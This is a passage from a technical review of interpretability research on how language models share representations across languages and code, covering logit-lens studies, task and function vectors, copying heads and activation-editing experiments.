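These are interventions, so they are better evidence than shared features alone. However, the operation swap needed features at six times their normal strength, though it began to work at about four times in every language. It therefore has the usual weakness of strong steering. The features for the operation and the content also came from English prompts, so these swaps don't rule out a space centred on English. Features from a Chinese prompt that worked equally well on an English prompt would be better evidence against such a space.

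The circuits were not identical either. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three requests, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. One important link, between the search for an opposite and the idea of largeness, seems to work by affecting where attention heads attend, which their method can't trace. They say the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes.

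To see how general the sharing is, they collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. For example, if 60 features were active for the English paragraph, 50 for the Chinese one and 30 for both, the overlap would be 30/80, or 0.375. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

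Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share a script. This suggests that larger models share more across languages, but it is a correlation from two models. Each model also needs its own transcoder, so differences between the transcoders might account for part of the gap.

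### Moving and averaging concepts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied word translation without a transcoder, by copying whole residual-stream vectors between prompts. Each prompt contained five words with their translations, followed by a word for the model to translate. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt. The answer depended on the layer:

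| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

A vector from before layer 12 changes nothing, so it probably doesn't yet contain the output language or the word's meaning. From layer 12, it contains the instruction to write Italian, but later layers still get the meaning "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. From about layer 16, the vector contains the meaning too. In this task, the model determines the output language before the concept. The order may depend on the task, because Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual recall that found the reverse order.

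This result fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept and its language separately, which would let it express the same concept in any output language. Or it might represent "book in German" as a single unit and convert it to Italian through a route specific to those two languages. The second explanation would require a separate route for every pair of languages, as translation without an interlingua does.

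To tell them apart, the researchers averaged the vectors for one concept across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average in place of the French word. If each vector is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then averaging $k$ of them gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging the representations across languages preserves the concept part but mixes the language parts. If the model instead combined concept and language into a single unit for each language, the average should be a confusing mixture, and translation into Chinese should get worse.

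The model translated better with the averaged vector, giving the concept's Chinese name a higher probability than it did with a vector from a single language. Dumas and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote that cancels errors in the individual vectors. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages produced no such gain, so the improvement seems to come from the variety of languages. The researchers report the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya 23, a model trained specifically for many languages. Llama-2-7B could also write a dictionary-style definition from an averaged vector, with similar or better quality than when it received the word itself.

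This is probably the best evidence that languages share content, because it is an intervention and none of the averaged prompts had English as the source language. It doesn't show that the content is language-neutral, though, because if the model had already converted each word into a form close to English, the average would also be close to English and translation would still improve.

The test also covers only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues mention the German word *Waldeinsamkeit*, roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they didn't study. Words like this would help test the English-centred account, since English has no single word for the model to pass through. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which adapts the patching method to study how shared spaces form during training, also notes that the earlier work used concept pairs translated by a language model.

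Grammar may be shared as well. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for parts of the vector space that control a grammatical behaviour in one language, then intervenes on them in other languages. It reports that, across fifteen languages and four models, models reuse shared mechanisms for each grammatical phenomenon. The largely language-specific circuits for determiners in the GPT-2 experiments suggest that not every part of grammar is shared.

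### Whether the shared space is English

Much of the early evidence for the idea that models work internally in English came from Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave it prompts with one obvious answer, such as translating *fleur* ("flower") from French into Chinese. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent at each layer.

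In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. In most languages, the English word became probable first even when the task was only to repeat a word.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work with concepts that are biased towards English, not that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. The logit lens can make a concept look English even if its vector contains nothing about language.

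Suppose one direction in the vector space represents the concept of a flower and another represents language, with Chinese positive and English negative. The output direction for "flower" is (1, −0.5), and the one for the Chinese word is (0.6, 0.8). English dominated the training text, so the English word has ended up more closely aligned with the concept. A middle-layer vector of (10, 0) is strongly about flowers and completely neutral about language. The lens multiplies it by each output direction:

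$$\text{“flower”}: 10\times 1+0\times(-0.5)=10,\qquad \text{Chinese word}: 10\times 0.6+0\times 0.8=6$$

After a softmax over these two words, "flower" gets about 98% of the probability. If later layers add 10 in the Chinese direction, the scores become 5 and 14, and the Chinese word becomes more probable. A researcher using the lens would see the top word change from English to Chinese, although the model never represented an English word.

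Almost every word token belongs to some language, so the lens cannot show "the concept of a flower, in no language". It also cannot detect anything in the vector that is perpendicular to all the output directions. Wendler and colleagues found that before layer 70 the vectors in Llama-2-70B were only about 20% as close to the output directions as those directions were to one another, on a normalised scale. Most of what the vectors contained was therefore not directly about the next token. The vocabulary also matters, because many of the German, French and Russian test words had no token of their own, and the English phase seemed weaker where words had their own tokens.

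Wu and colleagues' results for Baichuan-2 support the view that this bias comes from the training mixture. When the Chinese-dominated model processed English text, its middle layers looked more Chinese than English until near the end. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, but the logit lens may have failed to reveal one. The closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, and Belrose and colleagues had already found that the lens works badly on BLOOM.

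Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the tool used. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a method based on where vectors lie, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The third method fits a cloud of vectors for each language at each layer, then estimates which cloud a new vector most resembles.

For the same vectors, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods did. In Llama-3.1, for example, the lens still gave English a large share between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, while the cloud method already favoured the language of the task. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the models, the three methods gave more similar results, with English playing little part. The cloud method also showed languages mixing at earlier layers.

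None of these tools gives a definitive answer. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer's output, so it can decode an English intermediate state as the output language and hide a real detour through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for that reason. Anything that correlates with language, such as script, can distort the results of the cloud method. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method gives only a partial view. Their own experiments measure correlations, so the results can't show which signal the model uses.

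*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the correct answer rises through the logit lens's rankings at successive layers in a similar way across languages, and that widely used languages resemble English most. The paper suggests that these languages converge on an English-centred process, but separate processes could also produce this similarity if they took a similar number of layers.

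### Why the steering results disagree

Schut and colleagues base their argument for an English-centred space partly on longer texts. They had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote the word. For Mandarin, the share ranged from 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, whose training focused on English. The problem with neutral concepts also applies to these figures, so the argument depends more on their steering results.

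The English advantage that Schut and colleagues found seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, but the experiments differ in several ways. Schut and colleagues steered towards 72 words and counted a success if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Wu and colleagues steered the general sentiment of a text. Getting a specific word into a sentence may depend more on directions near the output than making a text more positive does, and English could have an advantage there.

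English vectors could also work better in a neutral space because they are more accurate. A model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more consistently, so a vector averaged from them contains less noise. Dumas and colleagues got better results by averaging across languages, which fits this idea. To test this, one could build vectors from many more Dutch or Mandarin sentences and see whether the English advantage shrinks.

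Another experiment by Schut and colleagues supports the idea that languages share one internal space. They took a model's vectors for the same question about a capital city in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. The model's accuracy usually stayed between its accuracies for the two languages. The language of the answer changed with the mixture, but the models tended to answer in English.

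Lindsey and colleagues suggest how both sides could be partly right. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for largeness respond to many languages, but they often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on additional features that select the right word. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This is close to the invented flower example, since the logit lens detects direct connections to English output words.

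### Evidence for separate spaces

*Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) concludes instead that decoder-only models develop a distinct feature space for each language. The paper borrows three categories from research on bilingual people. Coordinate learners keep their languages in separate systems, sub-coordinate learners understand one language through another, and compound learners connect both to a common set of concepts. In a model, these roughly correspond, in order, to separate regions for each language, English as a pivot, and one shared space.

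He used 1,000 aligned sentences in each of 21 languages and two decoder-only models, BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters and mGPT with 1.3 billion. At each layer, he trained a small classifier to identify the language from a token's vector and measured how much the vector reduced its uncertainty:

$$I=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y\mid \varnothing)}$$

$H(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the uncertainty about the language $Y$ without any information, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains after the classifier receives the vector $X$. With 21 equally common languages, the starting uncertainty is about 4.4 bits. If 0.44 bits remain, the score is 0.9.

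In both models, the score rose towards the later layers and was higher for languages in the training data than for others. Predicting a word's part of speech and its language together also became easier with depth. Basirat takes this to mean that even grammatical categories common to all the languages lie inside language-specific spaces. He also looked at which numbers in the vectors contributed most to the next token, and found that many of them contributed differently in different languages. Encoder-only models such as mBERT showed more mixing in their middle layers.

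The results are also evidence against an English pivot. In both models, the other languages moved further from English in the middle layers, where a pivot should have brought them closer. Near the end, they moved sharply back towards English in mGPT and away from it in BLOOM.

The evidence for separate spaces is less conclusive. A classifier can identify the language perfectly even when the content is shared, as long as each vector also has a part that encodes the language. In the frozen river example, the third number alone separates English from Chinese, yet the sentence is still closer to its translation than to the unrelated sentence. A classifier could also identify both the part of speech and the language if a vector stores them independently. The separation increases towards the output, where a model has to prepare words in a particular language, so it may come more from producing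 words than from processing meaning.

The test for differing contributions may also be too sensitive, because with roughly 15,000 to 28,000 tokens per language, even a very small average difference can be statistically significant. Basirat's study focuses on parts of speech, which reveal little about whether a sentence's content is shared across languages, and it includes no interventions. He acknowledges that it covers a narrow range of linguistic properties and models. Both decoder-only models are small, and they may be poor guides to current models if larger models share more across languages, as Lindsey and colleagues' comparison suggests.

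Basirat's findings rule out a space that keeps no trace of the language. That fits *Double Trouble*, where the second training language changed how a model arranged English concepts. Stronger evidence for separate spaces would require an intervention, such as disabling the features that distinguish French and checking whether German is unaffected. Tezuka and Inoue came closest to the opposite test with their experiment on transfer neurons, which reduced the similarity between translations. A model with fully separate spaces would have had little such similarity to begin with.

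## How the model represents the instruction to convert

To convert a word, a model has to represent the operation as well as the word itself. Given "bread", it has to represent whether the user wants the French equivalent, the plural or the opposite. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that changing the features for "opposite" changes what the model does to a word. Earlier experiments looked for the operation in prompts that never name it and instead give a few worked examples, like "dog → chien, house → maison, bread →". The model has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning.

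### Task vectors

One possibility is that the model first works out the task from the examples and then applies it to the new word. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, write this as

$$T([S,x])=f\big(x;\theta(S)\big),$$

where $T$ is the model, $S$ the set of examples and $x$ the new word. The task vector $\theta(S)$ summarises the examples without depending on $x$. This is a strong claim, because in an ordinary run every layer can attend to both the examples and the new word. For English to French, the test goes like this:

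1. Give the model "dog → chien, house → maison, plum →". "Plum" is a dummy word that keeps information about the real one out of the vector.
2. Save the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after a middle layer $L$.
3. Start a new run with only "bread →", which contains no examples and no French.
4. At layer $L$, replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

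If the model writes *pain*, the saved vector was enough to specify the task. In LLaMA 13B, this procedure gave the right French word 70% of the time, compared with 84% when the prompt included the examples and 15% when it had only the word and an arrow. Over 18 tasks and seven models, the vector preserved about 80–90% of normal accuracy.

The vectors worked less well in some cases than the averages suggest. In Pythia 2.8B, the English-to-French vector scored 28%, compared with 60% with the examples, while the French-to-English vector scored 64%, compared with 82%. The LLaMA models showed no consistent gap of this kind. A small model may need more than one vector to produce words in a language it knows poorly.

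In normal use the examples stay in the prompt, so the later layers could use them directly instead of the vector. Hendel and colleagues tested this by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model's output matched the inserted vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. The later layers evidently rely mostly on the vector, at least in tasks with one-token answers, the only kind in the study.

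### Function vectors

A task vector copies everything at one position, including information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that bring the task information there. They averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "dog" might go with *maison*, and ran the model again. During this run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

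They repeated this for every head and many tasks. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest average effect. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The set is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

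On six tasks, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on words given without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, adding the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These tests used only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can reproduce.

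The English-French vector gave the right word 45% of the time and also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the vector it wrote *tous les jours*. When the prompt asked for a synonym of "link", the model answered *lien* and continued in French. The vector seems to represent "answer in French" more than "translate this word". The two are hard to tell apart in translation, because the content and the target language already specify most of the task.

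The vector's closest vocabulary tokens don't explain how it works. The country-capital vector decodes to cities such as Moscow and Paris, but the English-French vector decodes to nonsense. Todd and colleagues built a substitute for the English-French vector that matched only its 100 most probable decoded tokens, and it scored 5%. A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary scored 42%, so a lot of the useful information was spread over tokens outside the top 100.

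### Instructions, examples and pictures

People who use chat models usually state the task instead of demonstrating it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". It replaces the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task, including random but plausible token sequences and instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on words given alone from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

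The vectors for instructions and examples came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, the two shared seven in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in two 8-billion-parameter ones. Individual heads also mattered less for instructions, so the task information from instructions seems to be spread over more of the model. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the model's activations.

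Models probably acquire much of their ability to represent a task from instructions during post-training. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, while the final reinforcement-learning stage made little difference. Vectors from the finished models also worked in three of the corresponding base models, though not in the Llama-3.2 ones. Those three base models could apparently use a good instruction vector before post-training enabled them to build one.

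*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers took task vectors from text examples, such as "persimmon: orange" for the colours of foods, and inserted them into the model as it processed a picture with no other information about the task. In Idefics2, a model that accepts text and images, this gave 51% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 18% when the same text examples were in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the model tended to describe the picture instead of following the pattern. The examples were in the cache, but the model often failed to apply them to a picture unless the researchers inserted the vector in the right place.

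Vectors from Mistral, the text-only model that Idefics2 was built on, worked equally well, with 52% accuracy. Idefics2 may therefore have inherited its task representations from Mistral and later learned to connect images to them. Text vectors also transferred to images in Mantis-Fuyu, which was trained on text and images together from the start, but accuracy was lower, at 31%.

Luo and colleagues also derived task vectors from instructions. These worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two kinds improved results. They concluded that text examples, image examples and instructions all lead to a similar task vector.

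Both sets of results can hold because Davidson and colleagues asked which heads supply the task information, while Luo and colleagues asked whether the total at one position has the right effect. Suppose two heads write (2, 1) and (1, 0) into the residual stream when the prompt contains examples, and two other heads write (1, 1) and (2, 0) when it contains an instruction. Both pairs add up to (3, 1). Comparing the heads would show no overlap, but the later layers would receive the same vector.

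Real sums are probably not identical, and transfer doesn't require them to be. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. Successful transfer therefore shows only that later layers respond to two vectors in the same way. Luo and colleagues also mainly compare text examples with image examples, which are both demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists, only that their method didn't find one.

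Another possibility is that models recognise a task with some heads and carry it out with others. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) distinguishes function vectors from concept vectors, which come from a different set of heads. It suggests that concept vectors might detect the task and function vectors execute it, but calls it equally plausible that the concept heads are only a backup, since they show no causal effect in ordinary prompts with examples.

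### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Attention also has to carry the content from the source text to the position where the model is writing. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This is enough to repeat a text exactly, but not to translate *pommes de terre* as "potatoes", because the French and English tokens don't match.

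Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of head, which copies whole words. They tested heads on words that the tokeniser splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a random sequence ending in "waxwing", followed by the same sequence again. At the token just before the second "waxwing", they patched one head's output into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this raised the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

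Token-copying and meaning-copying heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied. Meaning-copying heads attend to "ane", the word's last token, which is the first position where the causal mask allows the model to combine all the word's tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind by replacing its outputs with averages from unrelated text. The prompts listed ten words and then began a second list for the model to complete, with each word translated into English, replaced by a synonym or antonym, or simply repeated. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

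| Task | Without meaning-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words when one kind of head is disabled, because the other kind can copy them too. The separation between the two kinds was weaker for single-token words, and disabling the token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia.

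Without its 32 strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing some of the words and their order. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build a list. Neither change was part of the task. When exact copying fails, the model apparently still has the content and has to express it again.

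To test whether the copied meanings are tied to a particular language, Feucht and colleagues reused the word-translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues. They took the outputs of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while the model translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. When they instead inserted the outputs of the function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the word's meaning stayed the same but the model answered in English.

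This separates content from target language much more precisely than copying a whole residual-stream vector, which past a certain layer transfers both. The separation is imperfect, since in both Llama models the head that scores highest for copying meaning also scores highest as a function-vector head, and 80 heads is about 8% of the total in Llama-2-7B. As with the earlier averaging experiment, the result doesn't rule out that the content is represented in a form close to English.

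### From triggering a task to carrying it out

An inserted vector could work like the name of a procedure that the model already has. Naming a procedure is useful, but it doesn't explain how it runs. Todd and colleagues likewise describe a function vector as triggering a task rather than performing it.

Antonyms show why there has to be more to it. Suppose the vector $v$ simply moved each word to its opposite by addition. Then

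$$e(\text{hot})+v=e(\text{cold}),\qquad e(\text{cold})+v=e(\text{hot}),$$

where $e$ is the vector for a word. Adding the equations gives $2v=0$, so the vector would have to be zero. A single nonzero vector can work for both words only if later layers combine it with the word in a more complicated way. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers insert them late in the model, as one would expect if they need several layers to act on them.

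*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly argues that none of the standard methods in this line of work can by itself distinguish a fixed direction that identifies a task from an operation whose effect depends on the input.

Nadaf's results support the idea that the vector acts as a trigger and seems to redirect abilities the model already has instead of supplying new ones. He tested 12 tasks on six models, using the average difference between prompts with and without examples as the vector. It worked best on tasks the model could already do without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. For instance, the vector for naming a word's broader category scored 90% in base Gemma-2-9B and 9% in base Llama-3.1-8B.

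Nadaf's vectors worked best in layers 2–8, but the logit lens typically revealed the answer only in layers 28–32, and the layers in between remain hard to read. In Mistral, adding the vector could make the answer readable in the middle layers. In Llama and Gemma, on tasks where the lens had failed to find the answer, adding the vector hardly changed what the lens showed, although the steering worked equally well. Different model families may therefore perform the same task differently, but the evidence comes from a single-author preprint and needs replication.

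*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains task vectors directly, and these are more accurate than extracted ones. They act mainly through a few attention heads, in the part of each head that determines what it copies. Vectors inserted early rotate towards directions relevant to the task as they pass through the layers, while vectors inserted later mostly grow in length. The paper describes this as largely linear, which is compatible with the antonym argument if the vector passes through the layers linearly but combines with the word nonlinearly.

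The heads that Feucht and colleagues identified explain part of how a model translates a word. Some retrieve the word's meaning, others set the output language, and later layers produce a word that fits both. How those layers get from the meaning of "bread" and the choice of French to *pain* is still unexplained. How the model forms a task vector is also uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but calls the mechanism poorly understood.

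### Combining vectors, and where they fail

If vectors identify operations, adding them might produce new ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They wanted the capital of the last country and had vectors for three simpler tasks: copying the first item, copying the last, and naming the capital of the first. Suppose each vector is a part for the position plus a part for what to do there. Then

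$$(p_{\text{first}}+q_{\text{capital}})+(p_{\text{last}}+q_{\text{copy}})-(p_{\text{first}}+q_{\text{copy}})=p_{\text{last}}+q_{\text{capital}}.$$

The results in GPT-J varied widely:

| What to do with the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted for this task | Vector made by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name its capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
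| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than the examples. It failed at translation, but the vector extracted directly for that task was also weak, so addition isn't the only problem. Christensen and colleagues had more success combining separate edits for a program's function and its programming language. Recombination can also work on a model's weights instead of its activations. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) combines vectors of adapted parameters to implement new functions, in networks trained specifically to adapt quickly.

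Even a single vector works only under certain conditions. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) found that accuracy peaks when the vector is inserted about a third of the way through the layers and drops sharply after that. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tended to work only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. They didn't work at all in its tests on Gemma 3, and the paper suggests they may be too weak for that model's normalisation and growing residual stream. In Nadaf's tests, taking the vector from a differently phrased prompt also lowered the base Llama model's English-to-Spanish accuracy by about 18 points, although most tasks lost much less.

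Tasks that need several dependent steps are harder still. Spelling a word backwards had some of the lowest scores in Nadaf's set, between 3% and 39%. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used a task that requires a model to track a changing state, and vectors taken from demonstrations transferred poorly to it. To change the state, the experimenters had to build vectors from the model's own working on that task and add them at eight times their normal strength. Translating a long text also requires the model to track how much of the source it has covered, and a vector that only identifies the task can't supply that information.

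## From prose to code

Code differs from English more than French does, which makes it a harder test of the three accounts. A loop that repeatedly divides a number by ten has almost no words in common with "the sum of its digits", so a model can't translate one into the other word by word.

### English words inside Python

Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to look for English in Llama-2 while it processed Python. In a list such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, a number follows the second comma, whereas an English list would often have "and" there. They examined 6,923 list commas in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In the middle layers, the vectors were closer to "and" than to the token that came next. In the final layers, they were closer to the token that came next. "Or" and "not", which are also Python keywords, scored lower than "and".

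This might mean that the model represents the idea of continuing a list before it computes the Python syntax for doing so. The "and" might also appear because it often follows a comma in English text, and the lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another test compared Llama-2's vectors with the names and values of function arguments. Python's `range` function, for example, takes arguments named `start` and `end`, and a programmer calling it supplies values for them, as in `range(2, n)`. Across 540 arguments, the vectors were closer to the argument's name in the early and middle layers, and closer to its value only near the last layer. The model seems to represent the role the next token must fill before it represents the token itself.

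Wu and colleagues then tried to change the code with English words. `range` also accepts a single argument, the end, so they took 159 calls of that kind. At the opening bracket, in layer 17, they added the output direction for "start" minus the one for "end". At the best strength, Llama-2 wrote the two-argument version, such as `range(0, n)`, in 67% of cases. They left out Llama-3 because it usually writes that version anyway. They consider it unlikely that the difference between the English words matches the difference between "0" and whatever value the end has, so the edit probably did more than push the model towards the token "0". But `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` produce the same numbers, so the edit changed only how the model wrote the loop.

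None of these tests involves turning a description into a program. Wu and colleagues considered comparing functions with their descriptions, as they had compared sentences with translations, but found that the two often correspond too loosely to have similar representations. This is a problem for a simple version of the shared-meaning account, but a description like "add the digits" leaves open the variable names, the choice of loop and what to do with negative numbers, so the vector for a finished function has to contain a lot that the vector for its description doesn't. An experiment that edits the model can avoid this problem, because it needs only the *difference* between two functions to carry over from one format to another.

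### Writing a program without rereading the request

To make such edits, Christensen and colleagues first needed to know where a model stores the request. Each of their prompts described a task and then gave a formatting instruction, which had the same wording every time. The model processed the whole prompt as usual, but while it wrote the program, the researchers blocked its attention to the words that specified the task. The keys and values of the formatting instruction stayed in the cache. They could still hold information about the task because the model had been able to attend to the description when it computed them. If the program was correct, the model must have stored enough of the request in a prompt state at those positions.

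They ran this test on 26 instruction-tuned models, using 31 tasks in each of ten languages, including Python, C++ and Haskell, for a total of 310 problems. The tasks ranged from adding digits to counting the numbers whose digits rise and then fall. Three tasks were invented, with names like "trelk", so that the models couldn't recall a known solution. A program counted as correct only if it gave the right output for all six test inputs.

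The strongest coding models kept much of their performance without access to the description. They also tended to be recent, and they either combined ordinary attention with local or linear attention layers or were fully recurrent. Local attention reaches back only a limited distance, while linear attention and recurrent networks compress earlier text into a running state. With any of these designs, a model benefits from carrying information forward during prefill, so the result may reflect architecture as much as coding ability. Post-training probably contributes too. The base versions of some models lost more performance, although Christensen and colleagues had to prompt them differently.

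The prompt state doesn't hold everything. In another test, Gemma-4-31B had to write a digit-sum function in Python while following up to ten extra instructions about things like recursion, variable names and comments. The formatting text had to be longer for the state to hold more instructions. The state was more likely to lose instructions that mattered less to the computation, although the model followed every instruction when it could see the description. So the model appears to gather the computation in advance and reread the smaller requirements as it writes, which fits parts of both the shared-meaning and token-by-token accounts.

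### Changing the function and keeping the language

The prompt state gave Christensen and colleagues something to edit. In their additive formula, the state $Z$ has separate parts for the function, the programming language and the strategy (a loop or recursion), and here it consists of the keys and values at the positions of the formatting instruction. To change function $f$ into $f^*$, they computed

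$$\Delta_F[f^*\leftarrow f]=\frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\Big[\bar Z(f^*,\lambda)-\bar Z(f,\lambda)\Big],$$

where $\bar Z$ is an average over prompts and $\Lambda$ is a set of languages that leaves out the one they were about to edit.

As an invented example with three numbers per state, suppose the averages are:

| Language | Add the digits | Multiply the digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
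| Java | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 4, 2) | (−2, 3, 0) |
| Rust | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 4, 3) | (−2, 3, 0) |

If the state for adding digits in Ruby is (3, 2, 5), adding the difference gives (1, 5, 5). This should make the model write Ruby that multiplies digits, even though the edit was computed without any Ruby multiplication prompts.

Real states won't be this tidy. Suppose Rust programmers have their own way of multiplying digits, and this raises the last number in that cell from 3 to 4. The Rust difference becomes (−2, 3, 1), the average becomes (−2, 3, 0.5), and the edited Ruby state becomes (1, 5, 5.5), with an error of 0.5 in the last number. Averaging over more languages reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it. With nine donor languages and only one such quirk, the error would be about 0.11.

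The researchers used the edits in three increasingly difficult tests:

- **Transport** starts from a prompt that names both a function and a language, and changes the function.
- **Installation** starts from a prompt that names a language but no function, and supplies the function.
- **Composition** starts from a prompt that names neither, and adds a function edit and a language edit estimated separately.

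The composition test combines a function edit with a language edit. The function edit might come from prompts that never mention Haskell, and the language edit from prompts that never mention multiplying digits. To pass, the model has to write a working Haskell program that multiplies digits.

They tested the three models that did best in the masking test: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that keeps what it retains of the text in a fixed-size state, and Pythia-6.9B, which had little training on code, as a control. The target language was never Python, because the models write Python by default and would have passed too easily.

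Edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits made in the target language. Function and language edits also combined well. Adding a strategy edit was much harder, and Pythia showed no comparable effect. These results are strong evidence against the version of the format-bound account in which each language has a separate region.

It is less clear how far they generalise. Christensen and colleagues chose models that were known to keep information in the right place, and used only four tasks that those models could solve without seeing the description: adding digits, multiplying them, adding their squares and counting the even ones. The prompts also described each function in identical words, so an edit may have been close to swapping one phrase for another. Edits worked less often when the donor and target prompts used different wording, though most still worked.

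The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. When the description was visible, they were too weak to override the words in the prompt, and when it was hidden, the model became much worse at writing code. Christensen and colleagues suggest that Mistral may keep reusable representations elsewhere, perhaps at the description itself or in the code it has already written. That is plausible, but it makes the general hypothesis hard to refute, because any failed edit could be explained by looking in the wrong place.

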